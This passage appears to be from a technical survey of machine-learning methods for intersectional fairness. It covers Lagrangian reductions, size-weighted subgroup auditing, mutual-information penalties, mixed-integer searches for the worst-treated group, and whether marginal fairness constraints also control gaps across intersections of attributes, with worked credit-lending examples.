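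A better step moves opposite to the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which is about (0.42, 0.49) and puts a weight of 0.79 on the first gradient. This step lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest average has length zero, no step lowers both losses at once, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point.

APFEx builds on this idea. It uses the shortest average when the gradients are compatible, gives more weight to objectives that improve slowly, and tries random weights when progress stalls. Its fairness penalty is the average absolute gap in positive prediction rates, TPR, or both, over all pairs of intersectional groups. The penalty has no FPR term, so it doesn't cover equalised odds. The pressure it puts on a group depends only on the group's rank, so groups P and S in the table above would each get 37.5%, despite their very different gaps.

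Mondal and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with ten runs each. On the four tabular datasets, training on intersections brought both gaps to exactly zero. The accuracies suggest that the models may have done this by giving everybody the same answer, positive in some versions and negative in others. On COMPAS, accuracy was 45.8% with two versions of the penalty and 54.2% with a third, and on a heart disease dataset the figures were 42.4% and 57.6%. Each pair adds up to 100%. On German credit data, all three versions scored 68.5% in every run. The theorem that APFEx converges to a Pareto-stationary point doesn't rule out constant answers, since a constant classifier minimises the fairness penalty and is therefore Pareto-stationary.

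The CelebA photographs gave a more informative result. The models had to detect a smile, and the groups combined gender and hair colour. The model trained to reduce both gaps had a TPR gap of 0.6 points, a gap in positive predictions of 2.5 points and an accuracy of 84.9%. The model without a fairness penalty had gaps of about 20 points and an accuracy of 85.9%. The 20 points may be for one attribute at a time, which would make the real improvement larger. This is a favourable case because there were about 200,000 photographs and only two sensitive attributes.

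### Cells that disappear from batches

Each step of gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a batch of the data, often a few hundred people, rather than the whole dataset. This works well for the prediction loss because everyone in the batch contributes to the same average, but a fairness penalty needs a separate average for each cell.

A cell that holds 0.2% of the data is absent from a batch of 256 with probability 0.998²⁵⁶, which is about 60%. Another 31% of batches contain exactly one person from the cell, so that person's predicted probability is used as the whole cell's rate. The developer would need batches of about 2,300 to reduce the share without this cell to 1%.

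Code must handle empty cells carefully. Some formulas add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives an empty cell an approval rate of zero. A pairwise penalty then pulls every other group's rate towards this artificial zero.

Nearly empty cells cause a subtler error by inflating the squared gap measured in a batch. If a cell's true soft gap is g, its predicted probabilities have variance v and the batch contains n of its members, the measured squared gap averages about g² + v/n. Training can lower v/n by giving everyone in the cell the same probability, which makes the predictions worse without reducing the true gap.

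A developer can instead draw a fixed number of people from every cell. Drawing eight from each of 160 cells gives a batch of 1,280 people. But each member of a cell with only 20 people then appears in 40% of the batches, and a flexible model may memorise their labels. If it does, the gap closes in training but may reopen with new applicants.

### Constraints with adjustable weights

A fixed strength s is hard to choose, since one group may need a strong penalty and another none. The Lagrangian approach gives each constraint its own weight λⱼ, called a multiplier, and adjusts it during training:

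error(θ) + Σⱼ λⱼ × (gapⱼ − κ), with every λⱼ ≥ 0.

Each round of training improves the model for the current multipliers, then raises the multiplier of every constraint whose gap exceeds the tolerance κ and lowers the others.

Agarwal and co-authors turned this into a widely used method in 2018, and Boubekraoui and colleagues describe how it works. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is just a count of errors in which each person has a different cost. Take 10,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 are creditworthy, and a group with 100 of these. Suppose the group's TPR is too far below the overall TPR, and the multiplier for this constraint is 0.05. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant normally costs 1. For members of the group, the cost becomes

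1 + 0.05 × (10,000/100 − 10,000/5,000) = 5.9.

The weight falls to 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9 for all other creditworthy applicants, because approving them raises the overall rate that the group has to match. Any learning method that accepts weighted data can then train the next classifier.

If the group's TPR is too high instead, the same multiplier gives its creditworthy members a cost of 1 − 4.9 = −3.9. The method handles a negative cost by changing the training label, so it levels down again by training the classifier to refuse these 100 people, with a weight of 3.9 each.

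The final result is a lottery over the classifiers from all the rounds. This removes the convexity problem because a lottery's error and rates are weighted averages of its members' errors and rates. In the example with the cut-off t, choosing at random between approving everyone and refusing everyone gives both groups a TPR of 50%, whereas averaging the two cut-offs gave one group a TPR of 100% and the other 0%.

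Boubekraoui and colleagues analyse the rounds as a game between a learner and an auditor, and prove a bound on how many are needed. For a given precision, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Comparing each group's TPR and FPR with the overall rates takes eight inequalities for one binary attribute and 4,096 for the intersections of ten, yet the second case needs less than four times as many rounds. However, the bound assumes that each round finds a nearly optimal classifier for the weighted data. Finding one is hard in the worst case, and in practice an ordinary method such as logistic regression is used instead. Dividing by cell size also makes the weights for small cells very large and noisy.

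The paper extends the method to more than two classes and to several fairness criteria at once. Each person gets one weight per class, and the class with the highest positive weight becomes the new label. The experiments used seven multi-class and three binary datasets, each with one sensitive attribute. In 90.5% of the multi-class comparisons, at least one version of the method beat plain logistic regression on fairness or predictive quality without being worse on the other. Predictive quality fell mainly on the two datasets with the most classes. With five classes, equalised odds requires 20 equalities for two groups and would require 1,580 for 80 intersectional groups, a case the experiments did not include.

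Demographic parity can be a poor substitute for equalised odds. On the Adult income data, the original two-class method with a demographic parity constraint made the error-rate measures worse than they were without intervention.

### GroupFair and its training times

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* presents GroupFair, a Lagrangian method that also accepts overlapping groups. It adds up the adjustments for all of a person's groups, so a Black woman's weight reflects the multipliers for women, for Black people and for Black women. One version trains a new classifier in each round. The plug-in version estimates everyone's probability of each label once, then changes only the decision rule.

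The table gives average training times in seconds. The combinations in the lower rows are those of any subset of the attributes.

| Dataset and groups | Retraining | Plug-in | Sum-of-squares penalty | Kearns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, separate attributes | 684 | 12 | 75 | – |
| Adult, separate attributes | 424 | 9 | 87 | – |
| German credit, separate attributes | 187 | 4 | 35 | – |
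| Law school, separate attributes | 69 | 4 | 68 | – |
| Adult, all combinations | 817 | 700 | – | 2,214 |
| German credit, all combinations | 40 | 13 | – | 822 |
| Law school, all combinations | 49 | 18 | – | 1,674 |

The paper describes both versions as one to two orders of magnitude faster than the method of Kearns and colleagues. This holds for the German credit and law school data, but on Adult they are only about three times as fast. The plug-in version also loses most of its advantage on Adult, where it takes about 80 times as long for all combinations as for separate attributes.

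For separate attributes, both versions of GroupFair gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the sum-of-squares penalty. The plug-in version exceeded its limits on new data more often, perhaps because its estimated probabilities were inaccurate. These experiments all used demographic parity, and those on combinations of attributes also weighted each gap by group size. They show that using multipliers for many groups is practical, but they don't show how well GroupFair achieves equalised odds, which requires estimating twice as many rates from smaller samples.

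### Equalised odds for reward models

Choi and colleagues apply the Lagrangian approach to the reward models used in training language models. A reward model takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. The method compares soft rates with those of a reference group. The soft gaps are not always upper bounds on the true ones, although Choi and colleagues state that they are. In the example of groups G and H, the soft gap is zero and the true gap is 50 points.

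On US census employment data, the equalised odds version reduced the largest gap from 11.2 to 7.3 points, with an accuracy of 88.4% against 87.7%. The unconstrained model's gap had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences with demographic information, and used them to choose answers for three small language models. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the equalised odds version lowered the bias score of Gemma-2-2B from 14.7 to 13.0, Phi-3-Mini from 11.9 to 10.9 and Qwen-2.5-1.5B from 11.4 to 10.9. The demographic parity version lowered the scores more, to 6.8, 9.2 and 9.1 respectively.

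In the equalised odds version for reward models, the label Y records whether the reward model itself ranks the preferred answer higher, rather than an independent fact about the person or the answer. The constraint therefore equalises the model's average confidence across groups, separately for the pairs it ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. If its average confidence in the preferred answer were 0.8 when right and 0.3 when wrong for both groups, it would satisfy the constraint even if it were right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The lower bias scores may be valuable, but they aren't evidence that training can equalise TPR and FPR.

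The guarantee also has a gap, because the algorithm as printed averages the parameters of the models from successive rounds, whereas Agarwal and co-authors draw one classifier at random. Averaging the parameters of fair models can produce an unfair model, as the cut-off example showed, so the proof needs either a random draw or an extra assumption about the model.

### Measuring dependence with one number

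A penalty can also measure the dependence between predictions and attributes directly. Monnier and colleagues turn their mutual-information version of equalised odds into a training loss. For people with true label y, the mutual information is

I(y) = Σ P(a, ŷ | y) × log [P(a, ŷ | y) / (P(a | y) × P(ŷ | y))],

where the sum runs over all groups a and predictions ŷ. Their penalty for equalised odds adds I(0) and I(1), each with a positive weight.

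A close relative is exponential Rényi mutual information, which squares the joint probability and drops the logarithm:

R(y) = Σ P(a, ŷ | y)² / (P(a | y) × P(ŷ | y)) − 1.

For two classes, R(1) simplifies to Σₐ P(a | Y = 1) × (TPR(a) − TPR)² / (TPR × (1 − TPR)). This is the sum of squares weighted by group size, divided by a number that depends only on the overall rate. When the gaps are small, ordinary mutual information is about half of R(1). Both measures therefore give small groups little weight. If the overall TPR is 80% and the lender refuses every creditworthy member of a group that holds 1% of the creditworthy people, R(1) is 0.04. R(1) is also 0.04 if two equally large groups have TPRs of 88% and 72%.

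The Rényi version has an advantage in small batches. For positive numbers q and r, q²/r is the maximum of 2wq − w²r over w. An optimiser can therefore treat each w as an extra unknown, take the group shares from the full dataset, and estimate everything else by averages over people. A batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of such an average, so batches that miss a cell no longer distort the gradient on average.

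But the formula still requires estimating all 160 rates from the training data. If a classifier treats 80 groups identically and the data contain 2,000 creditworthy people, chance differences alone produce an R(1) of about 0.04, as much as refusing everyone in the 1% group would.

Experiments by Monnier and colleagues also suggest this, although they tested equal opportunity rather than equalised odds. They trained a small neural network on the Adult data with sex, race and relationship status, which gave eight groups. Bringing every TPR gap within 20 points took a penalty strength of about 12.6, while 0.16 was enough for demographic parity. TPR results were weaker mainly for non-white groups, since only about a quarter of the people in the data have positive labels.

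In another experiment, with 20 groups and demographic parity, they compared their penalty with one that adds up the groups' gaps without weighting them by group size. At the highest penalty strength, theirs left a total gap of 0.19 and an accuracy of 78.8%. The unweighted penalty left a total gap of 0.08, but accuracy was only 60.2%, lower than if the model had predicted a low income for everybody.

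Mutual information still needs a list of groups, so a developer has to cut age into bands. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, avoid this by using distance covariance, which measures whether pairs of people who differ more in their attributes also tend to differ more in their predictions. It is zero only when the predictions are independent of the attributes, and it can use age as a number alongside categories such as ethnicity. One version joins all the attributes into a single vector, so it also detects patterns that appear only in combinations of attributes.

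On COMPAS, Lee and colleagues first applied their penalty to a binary attribute, white or non-white. The difference between the two groups shrank, but differences by gender and among the non-white groups remained. When the penalty included gender and the full list of ethnicities, average predictions became close across groups, including the intersections of gender and ethnicity. They also applied the method to motor insurance claims, where the model predicts a number rather than a class.

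Lee and colleagues target demographic parity. For equalised odds, a developer could compute the same penalty separately for people with positive and with negative labels, though they don't test this. The computation grows with the square of the number of people, so doubling a batch quadruples it. The method needs no cells, but a small group can't have much influence, because people from a group with 1% of the population appear in only about 2% of the pairs.

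## What can be done when there are too many groups to list?

Distance covariance needs no list of groups, but it gives one number for the whole population and doesn't identify the people whom the classifier treats badly. Kearns and colleagues instead define a subgroup class, a family of groups given by a rule, and require every group in the family to have nearly the overall error rate. A program searches the family for the worst-treated group, so nobody has to list them all.

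Concern about having too many groups is older than these methods. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued the carmaker over a seniority system that worked against Black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) recounts that the court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, and that the judge was concerned about the proliferation of protected classes.

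### Groups given by a rule

The two subgroup classes that matter most here are conjunctions and linear threshold functions. A conjunction requires particular values of some attributes and leaves the rest open, as in "women over 60". Conjunctions are the 3^M combinations counted earlier. A linear threshold function gives each attribute a number of points, and the group is everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. If being Black and being a man are worth one point each, a cut-off of two picks out Black men, and a cut-off of one picks out everyone who is Black, male or both.

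Linear thresholds can express every conjunction of attributes and also work with numerical attributes, so age does not have to be split into bands. With 18 numerical attributes, they can divide 1,994 records in up to about 7 × 10⁴³ ways.

The rule that defines groups still has to exclude some sets of people. If every possible set counted as a group, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the people it wrongly approves, whose FPR is 100% by construction. Kearns and colleagues regard that complaint as overfitting. They allow only classes of groups with a limited VC dimension, the largest number of people that a class can divide in every possible way. For linear thresholds, this dimension is the number of attributes plus one. The data needed for an audit grow roughly in proportion to it, however many groups the class contains.

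An outside auditor can work with the sensitive attributes, the true labels and the decisions, without knowing what other features the classifier uses, such as consumer data that a credit scoring company has bought.

### What the false-positive condition allows

For every group g in the class, Kearns and colleagues require

P(in g and Y = 0) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ.

The first factor is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a negative label. The second is the gap between the group's FPR and the overall FPR. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are in a group and have negative labels, and the classifier approves 150 of them, giving the group an FPR of 30%. If the overall FPR is 20%, the product is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The group would have 100 false positives at the overall rate, so it has 50 more than that, or 0.5% of the 10,000 people. γ therefore limits a group's surplus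 or shortfall of false positives as a share of the whole population.

Full equalised odds needs the same condition for false negatives:

P(in g and Y = 1) × |FNR(g) − FNR| ≤ γ,

where the false negative rate (FNR) is one minus the TPR, so the gap is the same as the TPR gap. Kearns and colleagues treat this half as symmetric and work out only the first. Their experiments also cover only false positives.

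With γ = 0.005, the permitted gap depends heavily on the group's size.

| Group's true negatives, as a share of the population | Largest FPR gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | Any gap |

If a model predicts reoffending for 100,000 defendants and a group contains 500 people who would not reoffend, the model could mark all 500 as high risk without exceeding the limit.

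Kearns and colleagues use the weights because a sample can't give reliable rates for tiny groups. γ allows for both small groups and small gaps. With the weights, a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of the weighted gap for every group in the class at once.

To illustrate their objection that the weights discount minorities, Foulds and colleagues apply the statistical parity version, which uses rates of positive predictions, to a majority with an 80% chance of a positive outcome and a minority with a 10% chance. The formula gives 0.175 when the two groups are equally large, and 0.007 when the minority is 1% of the population. On the Adult census data, the weighted gaps tended to rise with group size, so a small group would rarely determine the result. They acknowledge that a utilitarian could defend the weights, since a small improvement for a large group adds up to a lot, and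 that dropping the weights would lose the statistical guarantee.

Himmelreich and colleagues add that a group can be small in the data and large in the population, because datasets often underrepresent disadvantaged people.

The critics have their strongest case when a group is a small share of a large dataset. With 500 people, the standard error of an FPR is at most 2.2 points, so the auditor could easily measure the gap that γ = 0.005 allows. Choosing a smaller γ when there are more data partly solves this. At γ = 0.0005, the gap for the 500 defendants could be no more than ten points. Small groups are also somewhat protected if the class contains their union, because their surpluses add up, as in the earlier example of ten intersections.

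Another option is to separate the two allowances by setting a minimum group size and one permitted gap for all groups above it. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) does something similar by selecting in advance sets of subgroups that are not too small. Groups below the minimum get no protection of their own, but the developer has to state the minimum openly.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

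Searching for an unfair group is equivalent to the familiar learning problem of predicting, from sensitive attributes, which people with negative labels the classifier approves. If membership in a group in the class helps to predict these decisions, that group's FPR differs from everyone else's.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 true negatives, of whom the classifier approves 500. One group contains 200 of the 1,000, and the classifier approves 150 of these. The rule "approved if and only if in the group" is right about those 150 members and about the 450 outsiders whom the classifier refuses, so its accuracy is 60%. Whenever the overall FPR is 50%, the accuracy of such a rule is

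50% + 2 × (group's share of the true negatives) × (group's FPR − 50%).

The group with the largest surplus of false positives therefore gives the most accurate rule. If a group has a shortfall, reversing its rule gives an accurate one.

Learning theorists call this agnostic learning, which means finding a good rule in a class without assuming that any rule in it is perfect. In weak agnostic learning, if some rule in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm only has to find one with an error of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ can be smaller than ε. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with an FPR of 50%, an efficient method for either problem yields an efficient method for the other.

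At other rates, plain accuracy is misleading. If the FPR is 10%, predicting "refused" for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies no group. The auditor can instead score each approved true negative 0.9 and each refused one −0.1, then look for the group with the highest total. A group with 40 approvals and 160 refusals scores 36 − 16 = 20, which is its surplus over the 20 approvals expected at the overall rate. This is cost-sensitive classification, a standard problem in which each person has their own cost for each possible prediction.

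### What is hard in the worst case

Because of this equivalence, hardness results from learning theory also apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Kearns and colleagues show that when groups are defined by conjunctions, linear thresholds or thresholds on polynomials of bounded degree, there are populations that no algorithm can audit in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Woodworth and colleagues had shown that training a fair classifier can be hard with only two groups, and these results show that even checking a finished classifier can be hard when there are too many groups to list.

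With four binary attributes, a computer can quickly check all 81 conjunctions. The theorem matters when there are many attributes, or numerical ones. It also concerns worst-case populations, whereas on real data, boosting, logistic regression and neural networks often learn good rules in classes that are hard in theory. Because the equivalence holds for each population, a method that predicts the decisions well on one dataset can also audit the classifier on that dataset.

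Hsu and colleagues studied whether guaranteed audits are possible when attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, again with the statistical parity version. For linear thresholds whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, they give a polynomial-time method that finds a group within any fixed precision of the worst one. For linear thresholds in general, they prove under a cryptographic assumption that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a useful audit, even if it only has to report whether a violation exists.

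The tractable case is narrow because it covers only groups defined by a boundary through the centre of a bell-curve distribution. Such a boundary always cuts the population in half, so it can't define a minority group, and attributes such as sex and race don't follow a bell curve. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives hardness results for these central splits too, so high precision probably takes a lot of computation even there.

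### The learner and the auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The learner chooses classifiers and tries to keep the error and the fairness penalties low. The auditor chooses groups and tries to make the penalties high. In the practical version, each round has three steps:

1. The learner trains a classifier that minimises the error plus the penalties for the groups named so far.
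2. The auditor takes the lottery that picks one of the earlier classifiers at random, and looks for the group with the largest violation.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor names the group and gives it a penalty weight of C. Otherwise it names nobody.

The learner responds to the average of the auditor's past choices and, as in the method of Agarwal and co-authors, turns the penalties into a loss for each person. Suppose C is 10 and the auditor has named the same group in a fifth of the rounds because its FPR is too high, so the average weight is 2. If the group has 10% of the true negatives, wrongly approving one of its members now incurs a loss of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, compared with 1 in ordinary training. Wrongly approving anyone else incurs a loss of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

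Agarwal's method keeps a multiplier for every group, which is impossible with 10⁴³ groups. In the game, the program stores only the groups the auditor has named, at most one per round. Weighting the gaps by group size also keeps training stable, because no cost can exceed 1 + C. Equal limits on the unweighted gaps would make the costs for tiny groups very large.

The result is again a lottery over classifiers. If the two players are close to an equilibrium, meaning neither could gain more than ν by changing strategy, the lottery's error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair lottery, and its largest violation is at most γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

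Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for reaching an equilibrium. In the first, the learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before choosing each classifier, a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader. This algorithm provably finishes in a polynomial number of rounds, but that number can still be very large. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula for the number of rounds gives about 66 billion, and each round requires training many classifiers.

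The second algorithm, Fictitious Play, is the three-step version above. It uses no random noise, and each player solves one problem per round, but the proof shows convergence only in the limit, with no bound on the number of rounds. The guarantees for both algorithms assume perfect solvers for the learner's and the auditor's problems, which are unlikely to exist given the hardness results.

### Results on four datasets

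Kearns and colleagues tested Fictitious Play on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict which communities fall in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive is a community wrongly marked as violent. The 18 sensitive attributes included the racial make-up of the residents and of the police, and average incomes by race. They used linear regression in place of both perfect solvers.

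Most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of about 0.21 with no detected unfairness to an error of 0.12 with unfairness of 0.025, which means that the auditor found a group with about 50 more or fewer false positives than expected. Among these results, error rose from 0.12 to 0.16 as detected unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, equivalent to about ten communities. By comparison, marking every community as low-crime would give an error of 0.30.

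Training settled, although the theory guaranteed little about how fair the result would be. C was 10 in the experiments, so even at a perfect equilibrium the proof allows a violation of up to γ + 0.1. That is almost no restriction, because no group in this dataset could have a violation above 0.175.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, added three datasets and compared the game against separate constraints on each attribute. They applied the separate constraints with a version of Agarwal's method, then ran the same auditor on both sets of classifiers.

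| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attributes | Did training settle? | Did separate constraints also make the subgroups fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Law school | 2,053 | 4 | Yes | Nearly |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | No, even after 180,000 rounds | No |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less well | No |

On three of the four datasets, classifiers trained with separate constraints had much more subgroup unfairness than those from the game. The exception was the law school data, but having few attributes does not ensure that separate constraints are enough, since Adult has even fewer and shows a large gap. On the Student data, the game removed all detected unfairness and added about two points of error, while separate constraints added more than three points and still left a violation of 0.002.

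A few classifiers trained with separate constraints had slightly lower error and subgroup unfairness than the game's classifiers, which would be impossible with perfect solvers. Imperfect solvers probably also explain why the game failed to converge on the Adult dataset. The unfinished runs still produced a range of useful trade-offs between error and unfairness.

Kearns and colleagues measured all these figures on the training data, without testing on new records, to study the optimisation by itself. With 396 students and a very rich class of groups, unfairness on new students could be considerably higher.

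### When the auditor finds nothing

Anyone can check a disparity the auditor reports by counting the group's false positives in the data. But a heuristic auditor can miss groups, so finding none does not prove that none exist. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that the unfairness they detect is only a lower bound, and Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression offers no guarantee even in principle.

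This auditor misses the unfairness of the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. The classifier's FPR is 50% for each sex and each race, so a linear regression of its decisions on sex and race has two coefficients of exactly zero, and the auditor finds no unfair group. But Black men are a group in the linear threshold class, and their FPR is 50 points above average. Black men with negative true labels make up 50 of the 400 people, so the violation is 50/400 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Adding the product of sex and race to the regression would reveal the pattern, but an auditor with many attributes can't add every possible product.

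In the follow-up, Kearns and colleagues checked their heuristic on Communities and Crime by reducing the sensitive attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, so that they could check a grid of 400 linear thresholds directly. Initially, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the thresholds had violations above 0.02. The first classifier had a higher FPR for mostly white communities. By round 7 the FPR was higher for mostly Black communities, and by round 13 it was again higher for mostly white ones. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no violation on the grid reached 0.0028. The heuristic worked here, but two attributes are a much easier test than 18.

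### Searching for the worst intersection exactly

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* replaces the regression with a solver that can prove that no group is worse than the one it finds. Mixed-integer optimisation solves problems with linear formulas and some unknowns that must be whole numbers. Each attribute value, such as "female", gets an unknown that is 1 if the group's definition requires that value and 0 otherwise. Each person also gets an unknown, which constraints set to 1 if the person has all the required values and 0 otherwise. The size-weighted gap is linear in these unknowns (apart from its sign, which takes one more unknown), so the solver can maximise it.

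The solver tracks the largest violation found so far and an upper bound on the violation in any remaining group. The search ends when the two values are equal. An unweighted ratio, such as the one in differential fairness, would not fit this linear form.

The tests used 2018 census data for California.

| Task | Records | Sensitive attributes | Possible conjunctions | Average number of conjunctions constrained in training |
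|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

The search tests used the statistical parity version of the fairness measure, with the true labels in place of predictions. A classifier that reproduced those labels would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, so the tests measure the power of the search but do not measure error rates. To audit false positives, one can run the same search on the people with negative labels.

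On samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the worst conjunction and proved it was the worst. Finding it sometimes took more than five minutes, but never more than ten. For linear thresholds, the solver couldn't complete the proof within 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), but it found notably worse groups than GerryFair, the software based on the method of Kearns and colleagues. The solver often started from GerryFair's answer, so it was unlikely to perform less well, but the improvement was large enough to show that GerryFair had missed serious violations. On the complete datasets, the search over linear thresholds was usually close to its final answer within ten minutes, although on the largest it took about 1.3 hours to find a worse group than GerryFair's.

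Conjunctions are also easier to act on. In the travel time data, the worst conjunction was white women, while the linear threshold group was defined by an inequality with 18 coefficients. This result also illustrates how an exact search for the largest size-weighted gap tends to find a large group and can leave a much worse gap in a small group unreported.

Hsu and colleagues warn that even the proof of optimality can be wrong, because fast solvers make numerical errors and use complicated shortcuts to prune the search. A solver can therefore report that no violating group exists when one does.

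For training, the same framework uses the false-positive measure and adds constraints only when needed. The solver proposes a classifier, a second search looks for a group for which the classifier exceeds the fairness limit γ, and the solver adds a constraint for that group and tries again. No run needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of possible groups. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people per task, with a time limit of four hours. Accuracy fell only modestly compared with unconstrained training, and the classifiers kept almost exactly to γ on the training data. On the public health coverage task, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded γ even on the training data.

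On new data, violations were mostly below 1.5 times the limit. γ was 0.01 for four of the five tasks, so in a training set of 10,000, a group with 100 or fewer true negatives had no protection of its own.

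## Can fairness on each attribute separately stand in for the intersections?

Searching for the worst-treated group requires a good solver, and weighting gaps by group size still leaves small groups unprotected. A simpler option is to equalise TPR and FPR on each attribute separately and hope that this also equalises them across the intersections. The lender with 80 intersections would need 18 equalities instead of 158. The groups are also much larger. If every attribute divided applicants evenly, the smallest marginal groups would be the five races, each with 20% of applicants, while each intersection would have 1.25%. The lender could estimate the marginal rates to the same precision with about a sixteenth of the data.

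Equal rates on the intersections guarantee equal rates on each attribute, but the converse is not true in general. When it fails, how much the rates differ across intersections depends on how the attributes relate to each other and to the classifier's decisions.

### When the ratios multiply

Molina and Loiseau found conditions under which the marginal gaps determine the intersectional ones exactly. They measure unfairness by the ε of differential fairness, which is the log of the largest ratio between two groups' rates of receiving the same prediction. They calculate these rates over the whole population, as demographic parity does, but point out that their results apply to equal opportunity if the population is restricted to people with Y = 1. Restricting it to people with Y = 0 covers the FPR, and the two restrictions together cover equalised odds.

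For an intersection of two attribute values a and b, Bayes' rule gives

TPR(a, b) = TPR × P(a, b | Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) / P(a, b | Y = 1).

The fraction compares the group's share of the approved creditworthy applicants with its share of all creditworthy applicants. Suppose that the two attributes are independent in both populations, so that knowing someone's sex gives no help in guessing their race. Each joint share is then the product of two single shares, and

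TPR(a, b) = TPR × (TPR(a)/TPR) × (TPR(b)/TPR).

TPR is highest in the intersection that has the favoured value of every attribute and lowest in the one that has every disfavoured value. The ratio between these two TPRs is the product of the marginal ratios. The table shows a lender with equal numbers of creditworthy people in each intersection.

| TPR | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
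| White | 79.2% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| Black | 66.0% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Both races | 72.6% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

The ratio is 1.10 for sex and 1.20 for race. Between white men and Black women it is 79.2/60, or 1.32, which is 1.10 × 1.20. If both marginal ratios were 1, their product would also be 1, so under these conditions equality on each attribute is enough to ensure equality across the intersections.

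The general theorem covers every prediction, so it also requires independence among the people the classifier refuses. With two classes, the conditions can all hold only if at most one attribute has a gap. If approval favours both men and white people, the approved applicants include a larger share of each than the refused ones do. Even if sex and race are independent within each set, men are then more likely than women to be white when the sets are combined. In the table, the approval ratios multiply exactly but the refusal ratios don't. Black women are 1.92 times as likely as white men to be wrongly refused, while the marginal refusal ratios multiply to 1.88.

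### How small gaps pile up

Even when the ratios multiply, modest marginal gaps can hide large intersectional ones. In the three-attribute example from *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, each attribute independently multiplies a base rate of 50% by 1.2 or 0.8, so the two groups on any single attribute have rates of 60% and 40%. Across the intersections, the rates range from 50% × 0.8³ = 25.6% to 50% × 1.2³ = 86.4%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore 61 points across the intersections, compared with 20 points on each attribute, and their ratio is 3.4 rather than 1.5.

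These figures are shares of positive labels, but the same arithmetic applies to TPRs under the conditions above. A lender could meet a four-fifths rule for TPR on each of three attributes, and the worst-served intersection could have a TPR only 51% as high as the best-served one's. With ten attributes, a ratio of 1.10 on each gives an intersectional ratio of 2.6. By the same formula, a developer who wants to keep the intersectional ratio below 1.25 with four attributes has to keep each marginal ratio below about 1.057.

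The formula can't hold for every classifier, because no TPR exceeds 100%. Suppose three attributes are evenly split, each with a marginal TPR of 90% for one group and 70% for the other. The formula would give the most favoured intersection a TPR of 114%, so at least one of the independence conditions must fail.

### Testing for independence

The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women meets one condition but not the other. Sex and race are independent among all people with positive labels, but among those it accepts, every Black person is a man and every white person is a woman. Both marginal ratios are 1, so their product is 1, even though the intersectional TPRs are 100% and 0%. In a milder example from Molina and Loiseau, two opposite intersections receive a given prediction 75% of the time and the other two receive it 25% of the time. Every marginal rate is 50%, but the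 true intersectional ratio is 3.

A practitioner can test the conditions with total correlation, which is the sum of the attributes' individual entropies (entropy measures unpredictability) minus the entropy of their combination. It is zero exactly when the attributes are independent. For TPR, the practitioner computes it among everyone with a positive label, then among the people in that group whom the classifier approves. The results are 0 and 1 bit for the classifier that accepts Black men and white women, and 0 and 0.19 bits for the milder version. For FPR, the practitioner does the same two calculations among people with negative labels.

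In a sample, total correlation is almost always above zero, even when the attributes are independent. Shuffling each attribute's column separately and recomputing it shows how much could be due to chance alone. The calculation works even when some groups are empty. Molina and Loiseau show that the error in estimating these measures depends on the total number of records rather than the number in each group.

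That convenience has a drawback, because a small group has little effect on an average over all records. Suppose two independent attributes each have a 10% minority, so 1% of creditworthy people belong to both minorities. The lender refuses everyone in that 1% and approves 80% of the other creditworthy people. Each minority then has a TPR of 72%, against 80% for the majority, and the product of the two majority-to-minority TPR ratios is only 1.23. Total correlation among the approved applicants looks negligible at 0.013 bits, even though the TPR for people in both minorities is zero.

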